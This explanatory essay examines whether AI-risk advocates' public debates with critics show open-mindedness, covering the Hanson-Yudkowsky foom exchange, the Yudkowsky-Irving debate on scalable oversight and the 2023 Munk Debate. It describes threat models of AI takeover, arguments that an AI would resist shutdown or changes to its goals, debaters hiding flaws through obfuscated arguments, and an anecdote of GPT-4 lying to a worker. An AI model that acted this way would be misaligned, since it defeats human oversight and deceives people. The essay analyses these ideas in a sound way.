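# Public debates between AI risk advocates and skeptics: open-mindedness or a platform?

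## Why AI risk advocates debate their critics, and what would show openness

Some researchers, writers and engineers argue that artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2008, some of them have publicly debated opponents on stage, on podcasts, in paired blog posts and in open letters. Here, an "advocate" is someone who publicly defends the claim that the risk is serious, and a "skeptic" is someone who rejects or heavily discounts it, whatever they think of AI's other harms. The most prominent advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. The skeptics include computer scientists, psychologists, economists and investors.

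Critics often call AI risk advocates a closed, cult-like group. Whether debating an opponent is as good a reply as it looks depends on what a closed group would do in the same position. Other critics complain that the debates give a fringe claim an audience and respectability it hasn't earned.

### The extinction thesis

The disputed claim, the extinction thesis, is that advanced AI may well kill everyone. The argument goes roughly as follows. Companies keep building more capable systems, and at some point they may build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it had good goals (the orthogonality thesis). Whatever its goal, it could pursue it better by staying in operation and controlling more resources, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown and seek power (instrumental convergence). Humans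 would then be an obstacle, and they would lose. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes the views of the "doomers", the critics' word for people who hold the thesis, and notes that none of this requires malice.

Both ideas have more exact versions, and the debates often depend on how these differ from the loose ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined orthogonality as the claim that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. His example is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This narrow definition helps him answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then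 act on it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts of that kind, a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. But he claims only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so a skeptic can accept the whole thesis and still think that engineers will in practice build systems with decent goals.

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence as the claim that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One such aim is survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goals, because it is more likely to achieve what it wants now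 if it keeps wanting it. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others can trust it as a partner in a deal.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a skeptic, has argued that a machine will have no desire to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. If Bostrom's argument works, no one needs to, because any long-range goal gives a machine a reason to survive. It is still in question whether real AI systems have goals in the sense this argument requires, and the two camps often debate this without addressing each other's points.

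### The cult charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is among those who think they do not. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World", on the website of his firm a16z, dismisses the extinction thesis as a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, wants nothing, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also makes an unusually blunt version of the cult charge, the accusation that advocates are a closed group held together by faith, insider language and deference to leaders. He writes that "AI risk" has "developed into a cult", one with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, covered the essay on the day it came out, 6 June 2023, sixteen days before the audience at the Munk Debate in Toronto voted on whether AI poses an existential threat.

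Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the same charge on 11 October 2026, when he told a television interviewer that an unseen force was driving the talk about AI safety. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he calls this force a "millenarian doomsday cult meets messianic complex" and identifies it as effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct charitable giving and that has made AI safety one of its causes. Without citing a source for either claim, Sankar said that America has roughly 2,000 AI researchers and that the vast majority share this worldview. He concluded that listeners should treat a researcher's warning as a theological critique rather than a scientific one.

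Andreessen and Sankar both have a stake in faster AI. Andreessen co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates and campaigns against supporters of regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Palantir sells software for deploying AI models. But people without such a stake also use the word "cult". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies it to belief in superintelligence generally, including the version that helps companies sell shares. On this view, the advocates and the companies they warn about belong to the same cult.

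The charge combines an accusation about beliefs with one about conduct, and the two need different answers. Andreessen makes his case by taking an encyclopedia definition of millenarianism (belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different) and inserting AI terms in brackets. This comparison of beliefs fits well enough, but it would fit equally well if the beliefs were true, and debating could not make the extinction thesis less apocalyptic. Debating can answer only the accusation of being closed, which concerns whether members hear outsiders, trust them, and can change their own minds.

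### Why a debate looks like an answer, and how much of one it is

People expect a closed group to keep its members away from critics. AI risk advocates seek out critics and debate them in public, so the inference is that they are not a closed group.

AI risk advocates also debate for reasons other than self-defence, and they did so before Andreessen's essay. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist movement, which according to Singal purports to help people overcome their biases and debate more efficiently and transparently. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), a hostile account, traces the extinction thesis to debates among academics and people on the internet. The blogger Scott Alexander, who challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate in 2026, gave a less lofty motive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he wrote, half in jest, that he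 had proposed an in-person debate because duelling is illegal, and he agreed with Pinker that such debates are bad for finding the truth.

A group's willingness to debate is evidence of openness only to the extent that a closed group would have been less likely to debate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that open groups accept a debate nine times in ten and closed groups twice in ten. An observer who starts at even odds should become about 82% confident that a group that debates is open. If closed groups accept eight times in ten, the observer's confidence should rise only from 50% to 53%. If debating would do a closed group little harm, it will debate too, and its participation will provide nearly no evidence of openness.

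There is some reason to think that debating critics carries little risk, even for a closed community. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen 2018) distinguishes two kinds of closed community that people tend to confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices, while members of an echo chamber may hear plenty of them but have learned to distrust anyone who isn't a member. Exposure to good counterarguments can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing or make matters worse, because leaders can tell followers in advance what critics will claim. When critics then make those claims, the leaders look more reliable than before. In Nguyen's toy example, a cult leader teaches that Martian ghosts control everyone outside the group and will try to discredit the group by calling it a cult.

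Nguyen uses this distinction against social scientists who take partisans' varied reading habits as proof that echo chambers don't exist. Such data, he argues, count only against bubbles. A list of debates is the same sort of data. It is decent evidence that AI risk advocates hear their critics, and very little evidence about how far they trust them. (Nguyen compares echo chambers to a standard account of how cults indoctrinate people, and he acknowledges that some scholars of religion reject that account as a way of discrediting minority faiths. His argument doesn't need it to be right.)

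The distinction also counts against the accusers. Andreessen writes that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that people should treat their statements accordingly. This and Sankar's label "theological" both give an audience grounds to distrust a speaker before hearing the argument. Those grounds might be good, since Nguyen grants that systematic distrust of outsiders is sometimes correct. Still, an advocate who wants the argument judged on its merits has an obvious reason to debate, because an opponent on stage has to answer it.

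Confident religious movements have debated outsiders too. Charles Taze Russell led the Bible Students, the movement from which Jehovah's Witnesses grew. Watchtower's *1975 Yearbook of Jehovah's Witnesses* (1975) describes a six-day debate in the autumn of 1903 between Russell and a Methodist minister, E. L. Eaton, and another debate in Cincinnati in February 1908 that thousands attended. The yearbook is the movement's own history, so its claims that Russell mostly won and that many of Eaton's congregation then joined the Bible Students are less reliable. But the movement remembered the debates as victories that brought in recruits, which suggests they had not threatened it.

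The example is less damaging to the inference than it first appears. The chapter *Religion*, in the scholarly book *Jehovah's Witnesses and the Secular World*, describes Russell in his earlier years as open to dialogue with other Christian clergy, whom he thought capable of salvation. His position hardened towards the end of his life, and under his successor, Joseph Rutherford, the movement turned vitriolic towards the mainstream churches. By 1915 Russell had lost his enthusiasm for debates, writing that they rarely did any good and that his opponents seemed to observe no restraints while his own side had to argue fairly. In this one case, interest in debate faded as the group became less open, as the inference would predict. Still, strong doctrine, public debate and successful recruitment went together for years, so agreeing to a debate is weak evidence of openness, though probably better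 than none.

### Five tests of openness

Better evidence of openness would come from actions that a closed-minded group would find difficult. Such a group could easily debate a weak opponent before a friendly audience under its own rules. Each of the five questions below concerns something harder for it to do. The questions are a working guide, not an established scale.

- Was the opponent a strong one?
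- Who controlled the format?
- Did the advocate state the opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts?
- Did anyone say what would change their mind, or record a change?
- Did the advocates' own community take up the critic's points afterwards?

A strong opponent knows the subject and has studied the extinction thesis in particular. A famous scientist who has never read the arguments may be easier to beat than an obscure one who has. Control of the format covers the wording of the question, the choice of moderator, the division of time, the editing, and who is in the room. An advocate who hosts the debate gives up less of this control than one who accepts someone else's rules.

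An advocate has restated the other side's view only if the opponent recognises it. Advocates often practise steelmanning, which means building the strongest version of an opposing view, but the version they find strongest may not be one that any skeptic holds.

Along with insults, Andreessen's essay contains a fair challenge to AI risk advocates to state a testable hypothesis and say what would falsify it. This is close to asking what would change their minds. He complains that they mostly reply that nobody can prove the catastrophe won't happen. They could instead name a crux, a point of disagreement which, if settled, would change their overall conclusion. Skeptics should do the same. Someone who is certain that machines cannot have goals should be able to describe the behavior that would persuade them otherwise. But keeping one's view doesn't by itself prove a closed mind, because an open-minded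 person can listen carefully to a bad argument and still reject it.

Uptake by the community is probably the most informative sign, because it happens after the audience has left and bears directly on trust, which is where Nguyen locates the problem. It would be a good sign if members repeated a critic's objection accurately, revised an argument because of it, or sent each other to the critic's work. A discussion devoted to explaining why the critic is stupid or bought would be a bad sign. This is also the hardest test to apply, since it requires reading months or years of what members wrote to one another.

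### Three measures of a platform effect

"Platforming" means giving a view reach or standing by treating it as worth debating. Critics who worry about platforming the AI extinction thesis often also accuse its advocates of being cultish. Fast Company's *Will AI wipe out humanity?* attributes the extinction story to two movements with "slightly cultish tendencies" and says in the same sentence that the story crowded out more level-headed discussion. A debate could give the thesis a platform in three separate ways, and one can happen without the others.

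Added reach is the number of people who heard the thesis only because of the debate. View counts overstate it because they include fans who already knew the thesis. Podcasters and debating societies clearly want to host these debates. Alexander describes an inbox full of their offers before Pinker had even replied. But advocates should not always want more reach. Palladium argues that by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and enormously powerful, advocates inspired the founding of OpenAI and other companies whose products they now fear.

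The direction of opinion change matters because an audience can like the thesis less after hearing it. But it is hard to tell what caused a change. After Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, the analyst David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Shor's figures in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, including the finding that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. News events can evidently outweigh any effect a podcast has, so a trend in national polls can't be credited to debates. Votes taken before and after a debate, or experiments on audiences, come closer to isolating the debate's effect.

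Debaters gain standing when more people see them as experts. A skeptic might lose no votes in the hall and still feel that sharing the stage had made the extinction thesis respectable. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender laments how reporters decide who counts as an expert on AI, and the magazine adds that they believe industry insiders too readily while ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". A debate at least gives the skeptic half the time. It may therefore raise the advocate's standing compared with no public discussion, but it may also raise the skeptic's compared with the usual frightened headlines.

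A debate can be both a sign of openness and a platform. The two tend to increase together, since a strong, well-known opponent is a harder test and also brings a bigger crowd and more prestige. An advocate who concedes a point gracefully on a large stage has shown some openness and has probably also won over listeners. A larger audience for the extinction thesis therefore doesn't show that the advocates were insincere, though a critic who thinks the audience should have stayed small could still object if they were sincere. Openness is easiest to distinguish from seeking a platform when advocates argue in front of people who already know the thesis, because there is little new reach to gain and the community's own reaction is visible.

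## Debates before the community's own audience: Yudkowsky with Hanson and with Irving

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent much of November and December 2008 arguing on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how suddenly an AI could take over the world. Scott Alexander, then a new reader of the blog, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers followed along. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question again in person on 29 June 2011, at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, later published both rounds as a free ebook, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

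The small audience makes this a useful comparison. When an advocate debates on a popular podcast, a critic can always say that he came for the listeners. In 2008 there were few readers to win, and many of them already read Yudkowsky every week, so a wish for publicity does not explain two months of long, technical posts very well. It may explain the Jane Street debate a little better, since a room of traders could be useful to an institute that depended on donors. That audience was also less familiar with his ideas than the blog's readers were, and few people raised their hands when he asked who knew what his institute meant by "singularity".

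### What was at stake

Both men believed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, but they disagreed about "foom", their word for an AI improving itself explosively. In the scenario, as the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) describes it, an AI that is better than humans at everything, including building AIs, builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still, until within weeks or even hours one of them can take over the world.

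This is only one part of the extinction thesis, but a great deal rests on it. If one system can outrun everybody else, its makers have to get its goals right on roughly the first attempt. If thousands of firms improve AI together over decades, people have time to notice mistakes, and no single system can overpower the rest. (A gradual transition could still go badly for humans. Yudkowsky pointed out at Jane Street that people with biological brains might get left behind either way.)

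### Hanson's case for a gradual transition

Hanson began by imagining UberTool, a company whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked his readers what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood it long before others did. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as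 a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be any different.

At Jane Street, Hanson added that the growth rate of the world economy had, by his count, jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the first movers gained less each time. Humans displaced their rivals completely. He thought farming spread about half through the original farmers expanding and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to industry but didn't take over the world. He attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily, which let rivals copy.

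His view of intelligence supported the same conclusion. He argued that a mind, like New York City, is good because of the thousands of particular things in it. A better-planned city in the desert wouldn't attract many residents. Likewise, an AI in a basement would start far behind the rest of the world, however elegant its design, and would somehow have to acquire what human minds already contain. Fast hardware wouldn't close the gap, because every competing team would have it too.

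### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden one

Yudkowsky imagined a scenario he called, in a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own to build an AI that can reprogram itself. As the AI improves, it also gets better at improving itself.

Much of his evidence came from biology. The human body has about thirty thousand genes, and most of the genome is repetitive, so the brain's design can't be all that complicated. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred, and admitted this was more intuition than measurement. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has almost exactly the same areas, yet four chimps can't compete with one person. Five million years is too short for evolution to have redesigned much, so a modest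 change in architecture must have produced an enormous change in ability, including the ability to create in hours the kind of content that took natural selection millions of years.

Computers could repeat that jump, he thought, because they run so much faster than neurons. If a machine did what a brain does a million times faster, a year of thought would take it 31 seconds. (He said that the time since Socrates would take about eight hours. It comes to about 21, which doesn't hurt the argument.)

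Yudkowsky needed a further argument to show that one team would beat the others, and he based it on how AI projects worked in 2011. They mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other, so a project that worked alone lost much less than a country that gave up trade. He compared the projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other. Hanson's best reply was that ideas leak in nearly every industry. Yudkowsky answered that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, keeps its secrets.

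### How close they came to a crux

Four days after the event, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. One team might find them first if only a handful of big ones remain, but if there are thousands of small ones, every team will have some and they will spread. Yudkowsky answered the comparison with New York by saying that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

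An audience member got Yudkowsky and Hanson to agree on something more exact. He asked whether a takeover by one project would be more likely if an AI took less time to go from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times human effectiveness. Both said yes, provided that the speed of everything else stayed the same. So they agreed about which facts would matter, though nobody could observe those facts in 2011.

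Yudkowsky found it embarrassing that he and Hanson disagreed. He told the audience that they both knew Aumann's theorem, which says roughly that two rational people can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other believes. Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, had argued that whoever could run simulated human brains 10% faster would soon control the whole market for them. Hanson said that being 10% better at one thing rarely brings that much, and Yudkowsky conceded this smaller point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient". Hanson had granted more than that at the outset, when he said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and somebody should be working on it. But he thought the chance was small, and that it was distracting people from more likely upheavals.

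### The vote at Jane Street

The audience voted before and after the debate on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33. The moderator announced the second count at the event, and Hanson published the same figures that week.

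It is much less clear what the votes mean. Yudkowsky's share of the votes cast fell from 53% to 49%, a swing of just under four points to Hanson. But the total also fell by twenty votes, while the gap between the two men changed by only six. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific" and took the missing voters to be newly undecided. A commenter on Hanson's blog asked whether they had left. If the moderator was right, the main effect of ninety minutes of argument was to make people less sure. That pleased Hanson, who told the audience they should be undecided.

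Hanson didn't claim much of a victory. He wrote that contrarians usually "win" such debates, and that he had recently gained ground against the economist Bryan Caplan too. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) suggested that this happens because most people have never heard anyone argue for the unusual view. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting a swing to the quality of the arguments, including a swing towards the extinction thesis among people new to it. At Jane Street, though, Yudkowsky's side started slightly ahead and lost ground.

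### What each said later

LessWrong's entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists later rounds of the argument. In 2014, Hanson responded to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", and Hanson replied. AlphaGo Zero was a program that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. This appears to favour Yudkowsky, since a fairly simple design had generated its own content and quickly passed what humans had built up over centuries. But Go is a single game, and Hanson doubted that one machine could get ahead at everything.

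Yudkowsky later wrote that AI in the 2010s had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. This was a real admission that his forecast had been wrong, but a comfortable one, because correcting the error made his conclusion more alarming.

Today's language models don't clearly settle the matter, because each man can find support in them for his earlier view. They learned mostly from existing human writing, which fits Hanson's claim that a machine would have to inherit what humans know. Their learning method is simple compared with what it produces, which fits the view of Yudkowsky, who at Jane Street had imagined a system that sucked the content it wanted off the internet.

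### How the Hanson debate does on the five tests

The debate with Hanson does very well on the strength of the opponent. Yudkowsky introduced Hanson as the strongest critic of the idea "by around an order of magnitude", with no obvious second. The praise was generous, and it also suggests that few other critics had, in his view, studied the idea closely.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky controlled the format. On the blog, each wrote what he liked for as long as he liked, and at Jane Street they had negotiated the wording of the motion. MIRI could have favored Yudkowsky in the ebook but mostly didn't. Hanson wrote about half of the 55 chapters before the postscript, and Yudkowsky wrote most of the rest. The postscript is less balanced because it ends with a technical report of about 150 pages by Yudkowsky.

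The debaters were uneven in restating each other's arguments, and Yudkowsky did worse than Hanson. One listener in the LessWrong thread noticed that Hanson often summarized Yudkowsky's last point fairly before answering it, while Yudkowsky seemed to reply without summarizing. The listener found Hanson "hugely more effective", but had leaned toward Hanson's view before the debate.

The best evidence of a recorded change of mind is small and comes from 2008. Hanson had listed conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the rest, and had used Yudkowsky's term "unfriendly" to mean dominant. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe an AI's goals, whatever its power, and questioned whether Hanson knew his position at all. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every item on the list and proposed more, many of which Hanson added. Hanson balked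 at "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement, and said he wasn't sure he understood it. Yudkowsky thought this factor helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't. They had cleared up a confusion over wording and reached a real disagreement, which few stage debates do.

Yudkowsky had founded the forum LessWrong by then, so its members' reactions are a fair measure of whether his audience took up Hanson's arguments. Some were dismissive. One joked about how potent Hanson would be if he ever argued for a correct position. But another reader thought Hanson had shown that it was unreasonable to assume a risk above 5%. When someone called Hanson's prediction that simulated brains would arrive first "crazy", another member replied that he was writing a survey paper to show it wasn't. More than a decade later, Alexander opened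 his account of a newer dispute about the speed of AI progress with a plain summary of Hanson's view, which suggests that the community had not written Hanson off.

### Yudkowsky and Irving at ILIAD III

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, part of a conference series on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Irving works on AI safety and is not a skeptic of the risk. He is chief scientist of an organization called Resolution and previously worked at several AI companies and at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The audience was as expert as any Yudkowsky is likely to face, and it was fond of him. *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (2026), published in November by a LessWrong user called gustaf, records cheering when Yudkowsky introduced himself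 as a well-known author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

Yudkowsky proposed that the two take turns stating beliefs that they held and suspected the other might reject. A hand near the floor would mean little disagreement and a hand held high would mean a lot. They would choose a subject to pursue in depth only after this survey. The method has no motion and no winner, and it guards against the common mistake of spending an hour on a point that turns out not to divide the debaters. It also makes each debater guess where the other differs, which takes some knowledge of the other's view.

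Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent systems, to be too difficult for current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work is supposed to help, and afterwards talked at length about scalable oversight.

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI useful feedback on work that its human supervisors can't do or check themselves. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A supervisor who doesn't understand the science can't tell a correct report from a merely convincing one, and so needs help from AI to judge it.

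Irving's favoured approach is debate between AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides and a human judges, on the theory that a false claim is easier to spot when a capable opponent is trying to expose it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), a post that Irving co-wrote, says that for this to work on a superintelligence, debate would need good human input, guarantees that the AI explores enough options in training, and a solution to "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest system builds a case so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. If these conditions are met, the post claims, debate solves outer alignment, the task of rewarding an AI for the right things, though it describes this as only part of the alignment problem.

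That list of conditions helps Irving's opponents. Anyone who thinks superalignment is out of reach should expect either one of the conditions to fail or the trouble to come from the part of the problem that debate doesn't address. Andreessen demanded that the advocates provide a similar statement of what would have to be true, but here the optimist supplied it.

The evidence on the other tests is thinner. Irving is obviously a strong opponent, and the hand signals gave neither man an advantage. The signals also recorded the size of a disagreement, but a signal at the start would need a second one at the end to show whether anyone had changed his mind. Three months passed before anyone posted the transcript, so it is early to look for a response from the community.

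### Does arguing with insiders answer outsiders?

The cult charge includes the claim that members defer to their leaders, and these debates are good evidence against that claim. Members of Yudkowsky's own forum said that he had been outargued, and his institute gave his main critic about half the chapters on their 2008 debate. In late 2021 MIRI held a series of discussions between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, and published the logs. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), the last of the series, ended by inviting the public to send in questions. According to Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, attendees at the LessOnline conference in June 2026 lined up to dispute the case for extinction one at a time.

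These debates do less to answer the accusation that members distrust outsiders. Hanson had been Yudkowsky's co-blogger, and Irving has spent years on the problem that Yudkowsky calls unsolved. Both accept that superintelligence is coming or at least plausible. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on the speed of the change, but was surprised that he would "grant the plausibility of superintelligence in the first place". To someone who shares that surprise, the debate looks like two believers arguing over when and how superintelligence will arrive, and religious movements have had many bitter disputes of that kind without becoming more open to unbelievers.

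Still, if only strangers to the subject count as outsiders, advocates can never debate a critic who is both an outsider and well prepared. One LessWrong reader said that the 2008 debate took at least twenty hours to read. A critic who puts in that much time will know the vocabulary and probably some of the people, and will start to look like an insider. Hanson came about as close as anyone to being a well-prepared outsider. He had a university post in another discipline, and he thought the central scenario unlikely and kept saying so. Andreessen and Sankar should accept Yudkowsky's willingness to argue with him for years as some evidence of open-mindedness, but it is much weaker evidence of how advocates treat a critic who thinks the whole subject is nonsense.

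## The 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued before a paying audience in Toronto for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Unlike Hanson and Irving, who debated Yudkowsky, Mitchell thinks the fear of extinction by AI is unfounded speculation and that spreading it does harm.

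LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. He and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT who also does AI research. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* notes that he is president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter that March calling for a pause in work on the most powerful systems.

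Mitchell had argued a similar case in February 2021, when she debated Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the Munk Debates podcast. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from Russell's research center, he defended the claim that "the quest for true AI" was among the great existential risks of the time. As Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate* summarizes it, one side argued that superintelligent machines might not be far off and might lack an off switch, so engineers had to design them now to be benevolent and stay under human control. The other argued that AI was nowhere near human understanding and might never get close, and that baseless fears were holding up research into what intelligence is. By 2023 ChatGPT had made the subject front-page news. Mitchell still thought superintelligence was remote, but her main complaint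 was now that fear of it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

### The format

The Munk Debates are Oxford-style. The audience votes on a fixed motion before and after the debate, and the side whose share of the vote grows wins, even if most people still disagree with it. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* records that the event sold out Roy Thomson Hall. Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements.

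Neither camp controlled how the debate was run. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, works for the organizers, and an advocate who later wrote a long post-mortem thought the debate was fair and Griffiths, if anything, sympathetic to the motion. Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is not limited to extinction. But the motion did not specify how likely the catastrophe had to be, or by when. In his closing statement, Tegmark told the audience that they didn't need to be certain to vote for the motion, since even a small chance of such an outcome was a threat. People who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 90% could therefore both honestly vote for it.

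### The case for the motion

Tegmark opened with the growing destructive power of technology, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. He argued that people can learn to use a weak technology safely by making mistakes with it, but may not survive their first mistake with something as powerful as superhuman AI. He set out the three routes to disaster he had in mind in more detail in an interview that Griffiths recorded before the debate, published by the Canadian news site The Hub (2023).

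Tegmark described three ways AI could threaten humanity. The first is an AI that relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't match ours. He compared this to humans wiping out species by cutting down rainforest for money, without wanting to harm them. The second is a murderous person with an obedient superintelligence. The third, which he called the most obvious and the least discussed, is competition. He argued that companies that keep human managers lose to companies that don't, armies with human generals lose to armies with AI ones, and the same goes for governments. As a result, people no longer control anything and the economy no longer needs them, even if nobody intended this.

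LeCun's standard argument, that machines will have no urge to dominate, answers at most the first of these. A docile machine would still be useful to a mass murderer or to a company trying to undercut its rivals. Tegmark was weaker at showing that machines this capable were on the way and could do so much damage. In an episode of the machine-learning podcast MLST devoted to the debate, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that he had given no credible mechanism by which AI's "blast radius" would extend to the whole species.

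Bengio spent more time on whether such machines are possible. The brain is a biological machine, he said, so there is no scientific reason why people can't build one that is equally smart. Digital computers would have an advantage because they can take in far more data and share what they learn. He said the systems of 2023 had something like human intuition but were poor at reasoning, and he didn't know whether researchers would fix that in a few years or a few decades. Once the method for building such machines was widely available, he argued, someone would probably misuse it, and a machine that acquired the goal of preserving itself might try to control the people around it.

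Bengio had come to this view recently. He told The Hub that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had changed his mind about the danger, and that he felt he should have paid attention to it earlier. His account counts against the idea that people adopt the extinction thesis through a closed community. He had spent his career developing AI outside Yudkowsky's circle, and he changed his mind after seeing what the technology could do, though he may have been wrong about what its abilities implied.

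### The case against it

LeCun presented AI safety as an ordinary engineering problem. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable through decades of work. He said they would do the same with AI, starting with systems about as smart as a mouse, checking that they were safe, and then building slightly smarter ones. If engineers could not make the systems safe, he said, people would stop building them, as they had stopped trying to build nuclear-powered cars.

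He also described a specific design, which he called objective-driven AI. Engineers would build in objectives and safety constraints that its behavior had to satisfy, along with something like empathy. He argued that it would have no drive to dominate, because that drive evolved in hierarchical social animals such as baboons and is missing in orangutans. He also argued that well-intentioned people would have better AI than people with bad intentions, because they are more numerous and better funded. His example was social media, where companies already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

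*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that LeCun, at a press event in Paris nine days before the debate, had called the idea of a grave AI threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". His position in Toronto was less dismissive. He told The Hub that current chatbots were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if someone managed to scale them up to human-level intelligence. He didn't think scaling them up would work, and he bet that they would disappear within five years in favor of something more controllable. He admitted that nobody had built his own design and that "we don't know if it works". His confidence therefore depended on an untested invention, and on companies giving up a profitable technology if the invention failed. Bengio replied on stage that anyone who proposes a solution has acknowledged a problem.

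Mitchell reviewed the ways AI might kill everyone and found none of them plausible for the foreseeable future. She focused on the scenario in which a machine told to fix climate change does so by getting rid of people. She argued that a machine smarter than humans in every respect would have the common sense to know they didn't mean this, and that nobody would give unlimited power to a machine that lacked it. Terrorists could attack with or without AI, she said, and either way would have to get past the many layers of institutions and technology that make societies resilient. She added that researchers had been wrongly predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s and 60s. She compared calls to restrict AI over speculative dangers to calls to halt vaccines for the same reason.

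Mitchell was most persuasive when she checked a newspaper story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about being a machine. She looked into it for her newsletter and told The Hub that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person had typed everything in and had suggested the hiring site. This is a good correction of one anecdote, but it is weak evidence about later systems, because AI agents that browse the web and carry out tasks by themselves have since become ordinary products.

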